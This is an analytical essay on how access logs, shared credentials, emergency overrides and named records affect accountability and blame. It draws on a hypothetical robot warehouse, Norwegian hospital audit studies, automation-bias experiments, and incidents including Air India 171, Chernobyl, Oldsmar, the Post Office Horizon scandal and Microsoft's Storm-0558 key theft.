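Respondents could name several roles, and the survey didn't link each reason to the role the person held at the time, so a senior doctor may have been remembering her first month as an intern. But the pattern fits Hassidim and colleagues' explanation. Medical students in Israel can change departments every week, while registering a new user is slow, so a student may finish a placement before the account arrives. When a ward is short of staff, especially at night, senior doctors also pass tasks to more junior staff whose accounts don't permit them to do those tasks.

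Nurses have narrow permissions too, yet they borrowed accounts less. Hassidim and colleagues suggest this is because regulations list what a nurse may do, so the hospital can match the account to the job. A nurse can hand a task outside the list to a doctor, but the doctor on call may have nobody to hand it to.

The warehouse could create the same problem unintentionally. Suppose a new operator, Ines, starts on Monday and her token arrives on Thursday. For three days she either does no work or uses Dana's token. If she borrows it, she learns Dana's PIN, and everybody in the room sees someone share a token without any obvious harm.

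Slow logins create a smaller but more frequent temptation to share sessions. If Eli needs 40 seconds to sign in for each of 40 overrides, he spends about 27 minutes of his shift signing in. Using a session that Dana left open takes no time. Interviewees in the workaround study also attributed sharing to a lack of time or of a free computer. A token that signs with one touch therefore improves the record more than a strict password policy does, because it removes most of the reason to borrow someone else's session.

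Hassidim and colleagues warn that stronger identity checks can make matters worse. Staff can leave a smart card in the reader for the next person, just as they can share a password, and a fingerprint check may lead them to return to paper forms. The warehouse equivalent of paper forms would be the service switch inside the robot, which leaves no log entry.

They propose letting any user take one action with the fullest permissions, while the system notifies a senior doctor or security officer. Unlike a borrowed password, this form of emergency access keeps the right name on the record. But someone still has to read the notifications, and there can be a lot of them, as Norwegian hospitals found.

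### When exceptions become routine

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that hospitals need exceptions to their normal access limits because nobody can predict exactly whose records a clinician will need, and because in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. Norwegian record systems therefore have two ways round these limits. Staff can open a record by giving a reason when they have an everyday need that the access rules don't cover, and they can use a separate emergency access in genuine emergencies.

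Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, quotes figures from Rostad's thesis for one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used the everyday exception 54,096 times, in 17 per cent of all views of patient records. They used emergency access 67 times. (Hystad gives this as 0.07 per cent of views, but on these totals it would be about 0.02 per cent.)

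A hospital can properly review 67 cases, about eight a month at each site, but not 54,096. At five minutes each, those would take about 4,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 28 people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the problem and concluded that a large hospital could not audit all such entries, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

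Checking a sample doesn't help much if abuse is rare. Suppose a member of staff was snooping on a neighbour in one exception in a thousand, or 54 that month. A reviewer who checked a random 1 per cent of the entries would have a 42 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them.

She might not recognise it either, because the reasons people give for routine exceptions contain little information. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large Oslo hospital, where a third of the heaviest users of the exception didn't consciously choose among the listed reasons. Of 17 such users interviewed, about half found the procedure irritating and the rest said you get used to it. Riksrevisjonen found that the listed reasons fitted the work badly and that the system accepted any word or character in their place. An entry that reads "Dana, reason: x" identifies the account but gives a reviewer nothing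 to check.

All four trusts in Riksrevisjonen's audit had procedures requiring routine log checks, but none carried them out systematically. They made few checks, mostly at patients' request. The auditors thought a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

Software can narrow the search. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which a program scored 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to clinic managers. That is few enough to manage, but the count doesn't show how many improper views had ordinary scores. A search for unusual behaviour is particularly bad at finding common abuses. If Eli uses Dana's token at every handover, the program will learn to treat that as normal.

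At 40 overrides a shift, the warehouse would have 3,600 a month. A supervisor who spent five minutes on each would need 300 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. If most of the overrides lift the same limit because pallets block the same aisle, the company should move the pallets or, after a safety assessment, change the limit for that aisle. The remaining overrides will be few enough to review, and unusual ones will be easier to notice. A process plant could likewise count how many safety bypasses each shift makes, how long they last, and how many share a cause.

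How long each exception lasts matters, as well as how many there are. At one of the Norwegian trusts, once one employee had opened a record by exception, other staff could open it under their normal access for 24 hours. The warehouse would have a similar gap if lifting robot 2's limit at 14:07 left it lifted until midnight. Anyone could then drive the robot fast without using an override, and the log would show only that Dana's key had lifted the limit. An override should expire within minutes, so that anyone who still needs it has to request it again.

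### What people do when they expect to answer for it

Personal logins might also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, looked for system features that could reduce violations by making users accountable. Two such features are that users can be identified and that they know the system keeps a log.

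In a later paper, *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) turned the idea into screen designs. They tested the designs at a large organisation where more than 300 people used a system of sensitive records every day. The test was a factorial survey, in which people read scenarios whose details the researchers vary and say what they would do. The designs made people feel more accountable and reduced their stated intention to break the access rules.

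The survey recorded what people said they would do, and none of them had a patient waiting or a colleague offering a token when they answered. Someone can sincerely say that she would never open a record without permission and still do it during a difficult shift. The survey is a good test of whether the designs discourage violations, because the scenarios differ only in the details under study, but it can't show how many violations the designs would prevent.

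*Justifying Breaking the Glass*, by Eargle, Vance and colleagues, proposes laboratory experiments to test whether requiring people to give a reason for using emergency access deters them from using it when they shouldn't, and whether the requirement also emboldens them to use it when they should. The paper describes research in progress and reports no results.

Other experiments measured people's actions instead of their intentions, though they tested how well people monitored a machine, not whether they resisted temptation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with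 0.18 for students without it.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for students without it, so removing it would have been a mistake. The worry for the warehouse is that an operator relies on the AI to warn of danger and doesn't press stop because no warning came.

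Unlike that experiment, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested whether accountability reduces such errors. It reports a series of studies with two groups of participants and concludes, as its title indicates, that accountability helps. Wilkins, in a thesis for Arizona State University, writes that a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) showed that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also finds surprisingly little research on accountability where people work with automated systems.

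The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights, and made some of them more accountable than others. The added accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

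One explanation is that professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. People who felt more accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people both feel more accountable and check more. If so, the warehouse couldn't make its operators careful just by logging their names.

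Eargle and colleagues define accountability as the expectation of having to answer for one's actions. Participants in a laboratory study may have good reason to expect questions, but staff at the Norwegian trusts, where nobody routinely checked the logs, could reasonably have expected none. A warehouse that wants its log to influence behaviour should therefore discuss a few entries with the operators every week, including some where the operator did well.

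### Whether a named record delays a stop

A log that discourages misuse may also discourage people from doing things they should do. The closest evidence comes from two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites. In the survey by Andresen and Aasland (2008), 5.1 per cent of respondents said that at least once they had not read information they ought to have read, because the system would record it. In the survey by Økland and colleagues (2011), 14.7 per cent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally should have read.

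The two surveys relied on self-reports and used different questions, so they don't establish a trend between 2008 and 2011. They also don't show how often staff held back from legitimate actions, or whether any patient was harmed. But the respondents were admitting to a lapse in their own work, which people seldom exaggerate, so logging probably does cause some staff to hold back.

The effect could be stronger for a stop. A doctor who reads a record for good reason can usually point to the patient, but an operator whose stop prevented an accident has no accident to point to, so her stop may look needless. Suppose a person is really in danger in one of every twenty doubtful situations. If Eli always presses stop, the log will soon show nineteen unnecessary stops under his name. If Dana waits until she is sure, she will have none, and a manager who looks only at the log may think she is the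 better operator until she stops too late to prevent an accident.

Hesitation also delays the stop much longer than logging does. If an operator spends half a second wondering whether she will have to explain herself, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another metre.

A log can also make operators press stop sooner. If it will record that Eli was on duty and did nothing for twenty seconds after a warning appeared on his screen, he has a reason to act promptly. Whether operators become slower or faster probably depends on which mistake the company punishes. If it reprimands them for needless stops and never asks about late ones, the log will make them slower to press stop.

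None of the studies above timed people stopping a machine under their own name, so they don't measure this effect in either direction. The surveys are about reading, Vance and colleagues asked about access violations, and the flying experiments never compared a stop button that records the user's name with an anonymous one. Researchers could make that comparison in a simulator, but they would need a large trial. If 95 per cent of operators pressed the anonymous button in time and 90 per cent pressed the named one, they would need about 430 simulated emergencies in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily fail to detect it, even though the named button doubled the number of missed stops.

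This uncertainty is another reason for the warehouse to let anyone use its wall button and to require names only for overrides. The company should say clearly in advance that it will support anyone who uses the urgent override to free a trapped worker.

### Blame for the nearest operator

An accurate record can lead to an unfair conclusion if it covers only some of the people whose decisions mattered. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over and so protects the technology's reputation.

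One of her cases was about an override at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off, which turned the fault into a partial meltdown. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the instrument they relied on gave misleading readings. Two days earlier, someone had left other valves closed after a test, and no indicator showed that either. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but chose to keep the reactor running.

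A perfect log of commands would have identified whoever switched off the pumps, but it would not have recorded the decision, made years earlier during design, to leave out the indicator. Better attribution of commands could therefore worsen the problem Elish describes by producing undeniable proof against one person and no evidence about the others involved.

How quickly evidence comes out also affects who gets blamed. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, video of the safety driver looking down was released within days. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months after the crash, a preliminary report by federal investigators described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and how Uber's system disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver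 may still deserve blame, since there were also signs that she had been watching something on her phone. But many people had seen the video and made up their minds before the report came out. In the warehouse, anyone could see Dana's name in the log entry for 14:08, while a fault in the screen might take months to find.

Elish argues from cases rather than a sample, so her article can't show how often operators take the blame. In one of her cases, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians after the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a publicised accident, and her examples concern public opinion, mostly in America, rather than court verdicts.

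The remedy is to record the other decisions too. Besides what the screen displayed, the entry for 14:07 could include which warnings it gave and how many robots Dana was supervising. It could also refer to signed entries for whoever capped the speed an operator may choose at 2 metres per second and whoever approved the screen's design. An investigator would then start with several names and would have to explain why she settled on one.

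### Separating learning from discipline

A full record can also clear people. If the log shows that the screen displayed robot 12 when Dana approved the command, that record is her best defence. If her token was already back at the security office at 14:07, a record of its return is stronger evidence than her word. Operators are not necessarily better off without a log, because a suspicious manager may still blame them on weaker evidence, such as camera footage or a roster.

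That defence works only if the accused person can obtain the record and someone is willing to read all of it. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, and investigators recovered its flight recorders two years later. The recorders made a fair investigation possible, and the report described frozen speed sensors, confusing feedback from the aircraft and poor training as well as the crew's mistakes. According to Elish, American news reports still concentrated on the pilots. Dana should at least have a right to see every entry that concerns her, including what was on her screen, before the company decides anything about her job.

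Non-punitive reporting addresses the fear of discipline. The employer promises not to punish people for honest mistakes they report, so that others can learn from them. The promise usually excludes deliberate harm and recklessness. Aviation has long used such schemes.

The warehouse could adopt a simple version. It would not discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, whatever the stop cost. Nor would it discipline anyone for borrowing a token or approving a command for the wrong robot, if she reported the mistake within a day. The safety team would read the named entries, while line managers would see only totals. The company could enforce this division by keeping the decryption keys from managers, which would be more convincing than only a promise not to look.

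This rule can cover every honest stop, but it should cover an override only if the operator reported the mistake herself, because it weakens the deterrent against careless overrides. The rule binds only the employer, so the injured worker's lawyer or a prosecutor may still be able to obtain the log. Operators should know that before they rely on the employer's promise.

Dismissing one operator after an honest stop could undo years of reassurance. The company can check whether operators still trust that honest stops won't be punished by counting the stops that turned out to be unnecessary. Operators who stop for every real danger in time will sometimes stop for a false one. So if the count falls to zero while the robots and the work stay the same, operators may have started waiting until they are certain.

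## Incidents in which the record did not settle who acted

Dana and Eli are invented, but investigators have faced similar disputes involving an airliner, a nuclear power station, a water plant, Britain's post offices and Microsoft's email service. In each case the record left open who had acted, or pointed to someone who hadn't. The pilots and the reactor crew used controls that required no credential. Staff at the water plant shared a password, post office staff had personal logins, and Microsoft's service relied on digital signatures.

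### Two fuel switches on Air India 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed into a medical college hostel in Ahmedabad about half a minute after take-off on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Both engines had lost their fuel supply, which pilots control with two switches, one for each engine, that can be set to RUN or CUTOFF. The switches sit between the two pilots, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026), so either could presumably reach both.

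India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. Live from Lounge's *India’s Air Crash Investigator releases AI 171 Incident’s Preliminary Report* (2025) reproduces its timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | Both switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | An emergency pump starts to supply hydraulic power |
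| About 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
| About 08:09:05 | One of the pilots sends a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The flight recording stops |

Both engines began to relight after the switches returned to RUN, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he didn't. The preliminary report paraphrases this exchange and, as NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) points out, doesn't identify who said what. Cockpit recorders normally keep a separate channel for each pilot's microphone, so the investigators may well know. Even so, the names might not settle who moved the switches. The question suggests that one pilot thought the other had moved them, not that he had seen him do it, and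 the other's denial is no more conclusive than one from Dana or Eli.

AI 171's flight recorder stored the positions of the fuel switches, but this data can't show who moved them or whether anyone did. A pilot could have moved them deliberately or by mistake, the switches could have slipped because a lock failed, or an electronic fault could have registered a change when they hadn't moved. According to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the preliminary report left human, mechanical and electronic causes open.

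The evidence about the switches is also mixed. Each has a lock that should prevent accidental movement. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that some Boeing 737s had switches with the lock disengaged. It recommended but did not require inspections of similar switches on other models, including the 787. Air India hadn't carried out these inspections, but the aircraft's maintenance records showed no defect in the switches since 2023.

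If the recorded times are only accurate to the second, two events stamped one second apart could be almost simultaneous or nearly two seconds apart. In that case, some commentators' argument that nobody could move both switches within a second is weak. The sampling rate matters in the same way as the clock error in the control room.

A later test of a switch doesn't resolve the question either. In February 2026, the pilot of a different Air India 787 reported that one switch had twice failed to stay in RUN during an engine start. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) reports that Boeing examined the lock and found no abnormality. In late July, Boeing was still inspecting the larger unit that holds the switches. A sound lock on this aircraft is only slight evidence about the lock on the aircraft that crashed eight months earlier.

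The final report had not appeared by the end of November 2026. In *Report of AAIB* (2025), the Ministry of Civil Aviation had told parliament that the preliminary report contained no conclusion. The AAIB's interim statement in June 2026 reported "significant progress", but Hindustan Times' *Year after AI-171 crash, new AAIB status report offers no details* found no new information in it. On 18 November the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was almost complete. Twelve days later, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022. The federation didn't claim that this failure had caused the crash.

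No official finding attributes the cutoff to either pilot or to a fault. Financial Express' *AI171 crash investigation remains under way* (2026) quotes the AAIB's position that an accident investigation exists to improve safety and "not to apportion blame or liability". Even the final report may therefore not make the judgement that a court would need.

#### Who may hear the recording

The captain's father has petitioned the Supreme Court for an independent investigation and asked that an external committee receive the cockpit recordings. The AAIB replied that Indian law absolutely prohibits disclosing the audio to the public, and that giving it to the committee would also conflict with the rules. It argues that witnesses will become guarded if they expect their words to reach a courtroom (Saxena, 2026, *SC Told*). Non-punitive reporting is confidential for the same reason. The reason is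 a good one, but confidentiality leaves the family dependent on the AAIB's account of a recording they can't hear.

Publishing part of the record also had a drawback. The Straits Times' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* notes that Reuters had reported an early assessment by US officials attributing the cutoff to one of the pilots, while the AAIB said it was too early for definite conclusions. According to The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026), the AAIB later told the court that stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses unresponsive. If so, speculation about who acted reduced the evidence available to answer the question.

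The AAIB could give the court a hash of the original audio file without letting anyone hear the recording. This would protect the family against changes to the recording, though not against a misleading summary of it.

Requiring a credential to operate the fuel switches would be dangerous, because pilots may need to cut the fuel at once if an engine catches fire. A camera above the switches could show whether a hand moved them and whose it was, though not whether the movement was deliberate. A separate sensor on the lever could help investigators tell whether the switch moved or only its electrical signal changed.

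### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 tested whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's pumps. The reactor's emergency shutdown button, usually called AZ-5, drove the control rods into the core. The plant's computer recorded the button's signal at 01:23:40, 36 seconds after the test began. Within seconds the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

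INSAG-7, a 1992 report on the Chernobyl accident by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes the findings of a Soviet commission that reanalysed the surviving data. The commission found nothing in the readings before 01:23:40 that required the crew or the automatic protection to intervene, and it couldn't establish why anyone had pressed the emergency shutdown button. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, maintained that the crew was shutting the reactor down because the test was over. Others have supposed that somebody saw the power rising and reacted. The signal recorded at 01:23:40 would have been the same in either case.

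The signal did not identify who pressed the button. Accounts differ on whether it was the shift foreman, Aleksandr Akimov, or the reactor operator, Leonid Toptunov, and one may have acted on the other's order. Both died of radiation sickness within three weeks. A personal key would have identified who pressed the button, but not who decided to. Requiring a key could also have delayed what may have been an emergency stop. A recording of the conversation in the control room would have been more useful, because it might have preserved both the order and the reason for it.

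Knowing who pressed the button explains very little about the accident. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. As the rods moved down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water also absorbs neutrons, so for a few seconds the shutdown increased the reaction there. INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor in the final surge. It put much more weight on the reactor's design than the advisory group's first report had in 1986, although it still criticised how the crew had operated the plant.

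Whoever pressed the AZ-5 emergency shutdown button at Chernobyl used it for its intended purpose. A log that named this person would have given the public someone to blame for a flaw in the control rods, much like the people Elish calls "moral crumple zones", who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Oldsmar's possible intruder

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed that someone seemed to be controlling his computer remotely. He thought little of it because his supervisor regularly connected this way. The county sheriff said that the cursor moved again that afternoon and that the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) rose from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants use small amounts of this chemical to control acidity, but it causes burns at high concentrations. The operator immediately restored the setting.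 The sheriff said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change.

The sheriff announced three days later that an intruder had entered the system through remote-access software. Federal agencies soon published an advisory that also described unauthorised access by unidentified actors. Massachusetts regulators told water suppliers in a notice that the plant's computers shared one password for remote access and appeared to have no firewall between them and the internet.

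The shared password didn't show who was using the session, and former employees, contractors and thieves may also know a password that nobody changes. The operator couldn't tell at the time whether the user was an intruder or his supervisor.

In 2023 the man who had been Oldsmar's city manager during the incident said publicly that it hadn't been an attack. The FBI said only that its investigation had not been able to confirm that a targeted cyber intrusion had caused it. That leaves open an outsider who left too little evidence, a person with legitimate access, or an accident. There is no official finding that an employee was responsible, so it would be wrong to treat doubts about the intruder as evidence against the staff.

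By then, people had cited the case for two years as a standard example of a cyberattack on a water supply. The first account was understandable, because officials had to warn other plants before anyone could finish an investigation. But to warn them, officials only needed to report that the plant was exposed. They could have published the details about the shared password immediately and described the intruder as suspected.

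Personal keys for remote sessions would have helped more here than in the aircraft or the reactor. A session signed with the supervisor's key would have pointed to him or to someone else who had his key. An independent record of connections into the plant would have helped establish whether anyone had connected at all, but it could have ruled out an outsider only if it covered every route into the network.

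### Post Office Horizon and the presumption about computers

Subpostmasters run branches of Britain's Post Office as their own businesses. From around 2000 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. It demanded repayment and often brought its own prosecutions for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, including cases brought by other authorities.

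A group of subpostmasters sued, and in the High Court's *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He called the first version, which ran until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found its replacement somewhat better at first, and a version introduced in 2017 much better.

He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied this for years. In the older version of the system, an inserted transaction could look as though someone at the branch had entered it. For years the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful accounts recorded when an employee signed in and out, but not what they changed in between.

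A shortfall in an account could come from a theft or mistake at the branch, a bug, or a change made at Fujitsu. Nobody could tell which from the subpostmaster's personal login. This was much worse than one colleague borrowing another's token, because the people who could make entries under a branch's name worked for the company that kept the log.

The judgment quotes notes of a 2010 meeting at which Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that affected dozens of branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts. According to the notes, this could raise questions of tampering, and changing a branch's data without informing it could have moral implications. Some people in both organisations therefore knew in 2010 that someone outside a branch might have made entries in its accounts.

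#### Rare errors and many accusations

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. The Post Office argued that Horizon was reliable overall because most of the enormous number of transactions it processed were right. But if, for example, 12,000 branches closed their accounts every month and one account in 10,000 had a false shortfall, there would be about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. If real thefts were equally rare, half of the subpostmasters with an unexplained shortfall would be innocent.

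A subpostmaster who suspected a fault also had trouble proving it. Fujitsu kept the detailed audit data, and the Post Office could request extracts under its contract. Subpostmasters had no such right and saw only the reports available on the branch system. The Post Office decided which data to request, and it was also the alleged victim and often the prosecutor. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it held that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems.

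English law added to the difficulty. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in a 1999 Act, on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence of a fault. Subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records to produce any such evidence, so they had difficulty rebutting a presumption that may be reasonable for a traffic light.

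Computers produce evidence in almost every case, so the old requirement to prove that each one worked would take a lot of court time, even when nobody had serious doubts. It could also become a formality, with a manager certifying a system she didn't understand. A narrower rule would require anyone who relies on a disputed record to disclose the system's known faults and name everyone who could change the record. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025.

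Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions through a 2024 Act so that the victims did not have to appeal individually. In July 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which covers the scandal's human impact and compensation. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could produce false data, while the Post Office maintained that the system was always accurate. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

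Signing keys that never left the branch could have separated the branch's transactions from Fujitsu's, as long as Fujitsu couldn't issue keys in a subpostmaster's name. An outside checkpoint would have exposed changes to old entries. Neither would have caught a bug that entered a false figure. Finding the bugs required comparing Horizon's figures with records from outside Horizon, such as a bank's list of the payments it had received from that branch.

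### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, intruders read emails from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, examined the case in a 2024 report. The board linked the intruders to China and called them Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for the group.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, a sign-in server issues a token, a signed statement that identifies the user. The email server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password. Storm-0558 had obtained one of the private keys that sign these tokens, so it could write a token with a mathematically valid signature for any user it chose.

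The key also should not have worked on most of the mailboxes the group opened. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, the email service also accepted it for government and business accounts. The email servers checked that the key was genuine but did not check what it was allowed to sign for.

Microsoft had also suspended its manual rotation of these consumer keys in 2021, after a rotation caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys past their retirement date. The 2016 key should have been retired in March 2021, but the servers still accepted it more than two years later.

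Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses but could not establish how or when the group got the key. In September 2023 it published the explanation that the key had leaked into a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the intruders had reached that file through an engineer's account. It corrected this explanation in March 2024 because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It no longer had the logs that could have shown the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough. The Board criticised Microsoft for waiting months to make the correction and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

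The US State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when the department's security staff noticed unusual activity in a log of opened emails. At the time, Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive licences, so customers with cheaper ones had no such record. Microsoft later made more logs available at no extra charge.

An investigator relying only on those records could have blamed the wrong person. The token was in an official's name, and the signature appeared to come from Microsoft's own sign-in service, but neither had requested the email. Investigators linked the activity to Storm-0558 through other evidence, such as the infrastructure it used and its choice of targets. They identified the group but not the individual who acted.

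Rotation might have made the stolen key useless before the group used it, but that depends on when the theft happened, which nobody knows. If the group had continuing access to the place where Microsoft kept its keys, it could have stolen the replacement too. A more direct safeguard is for the sign-in server to record each token it issues, so that this record can be compared with the tokens the email servers accept. If an email server accepted a token that the sign-in server has no record of issuing, either the token was forged or the record is incomplete. This is the same kind of check as comparing the console's log with the robot controller's record.

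### Which safeguards would have helped

The table lists the main break in the chain between person and log in each case, and what each safeguard could have contributed.

| Case | Where the chain broke | Personal or per-shift key | Outside checkpoint | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air India 171 | No link from the switch position to a person | Unsafe on a fuel switch | Could only confirm that the recordings are unaltered | Camera and lever sensor |
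| Chernobyl | No recorded name or reason | A name, but no reason | No help | Recording of the control room |
| Oldsmar | Shared password | Could distinguish users | Little help | Log of every outside connection |
| Horizon | False entries and a keeper who could change them | Could distinguish the branch from Fujitsu | Could expose later changes | Bank records |
| Microsoft | Stolen key and missing logs | Earlier expiry, if the group couldn't steal the next key | No help with logs that Microsoft didn't keep | List of issued tokens |

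An independent record would have helped in all five cases, though it would have helped answer different questions. At Oldsmar it could have shown whether there was an intruder. At Microsoft it could have revealed that tokens were forged, but not who forged them. Personal keys would have helped most at Oldsmar, where the password did not show who had used it. An outside checkpoint would have made a clear difference only in the Horizon case.

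Some questions would have remained open even with all three safeguards in place. Camera footage of a pilot's hand would not have shown whether the pilot meant to cut the fuel. If a Fujitsu employee had signed a correcting entry with a personal key, investigators would have known who made the correction but not whether the figure was right.

Several of the wrong or premature answers came from people who had a reason to want an answer. A sheriff had to warn the public, Microsoft had to explain a theft to its customers, and the Post Office wanted its money. An investigator's form should therefore include "not established" as a normal result, with space to list the evidence that could change it. Otherwise, investigators may accept a name in a log because it's the only one available.

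These five cases can't show how often logs fail to identify the right person, because each was included for a failure or an unresolved dispute. Estimating that rate would also require the number of investigations that a log settled quickly, which nobody has counted. The selection also affects the comparison of safeguards. If an outside checkpoint deters a company from rewriting its log, there is no incident to include in the table, so checkpoints may be more useful than these cases suggest.
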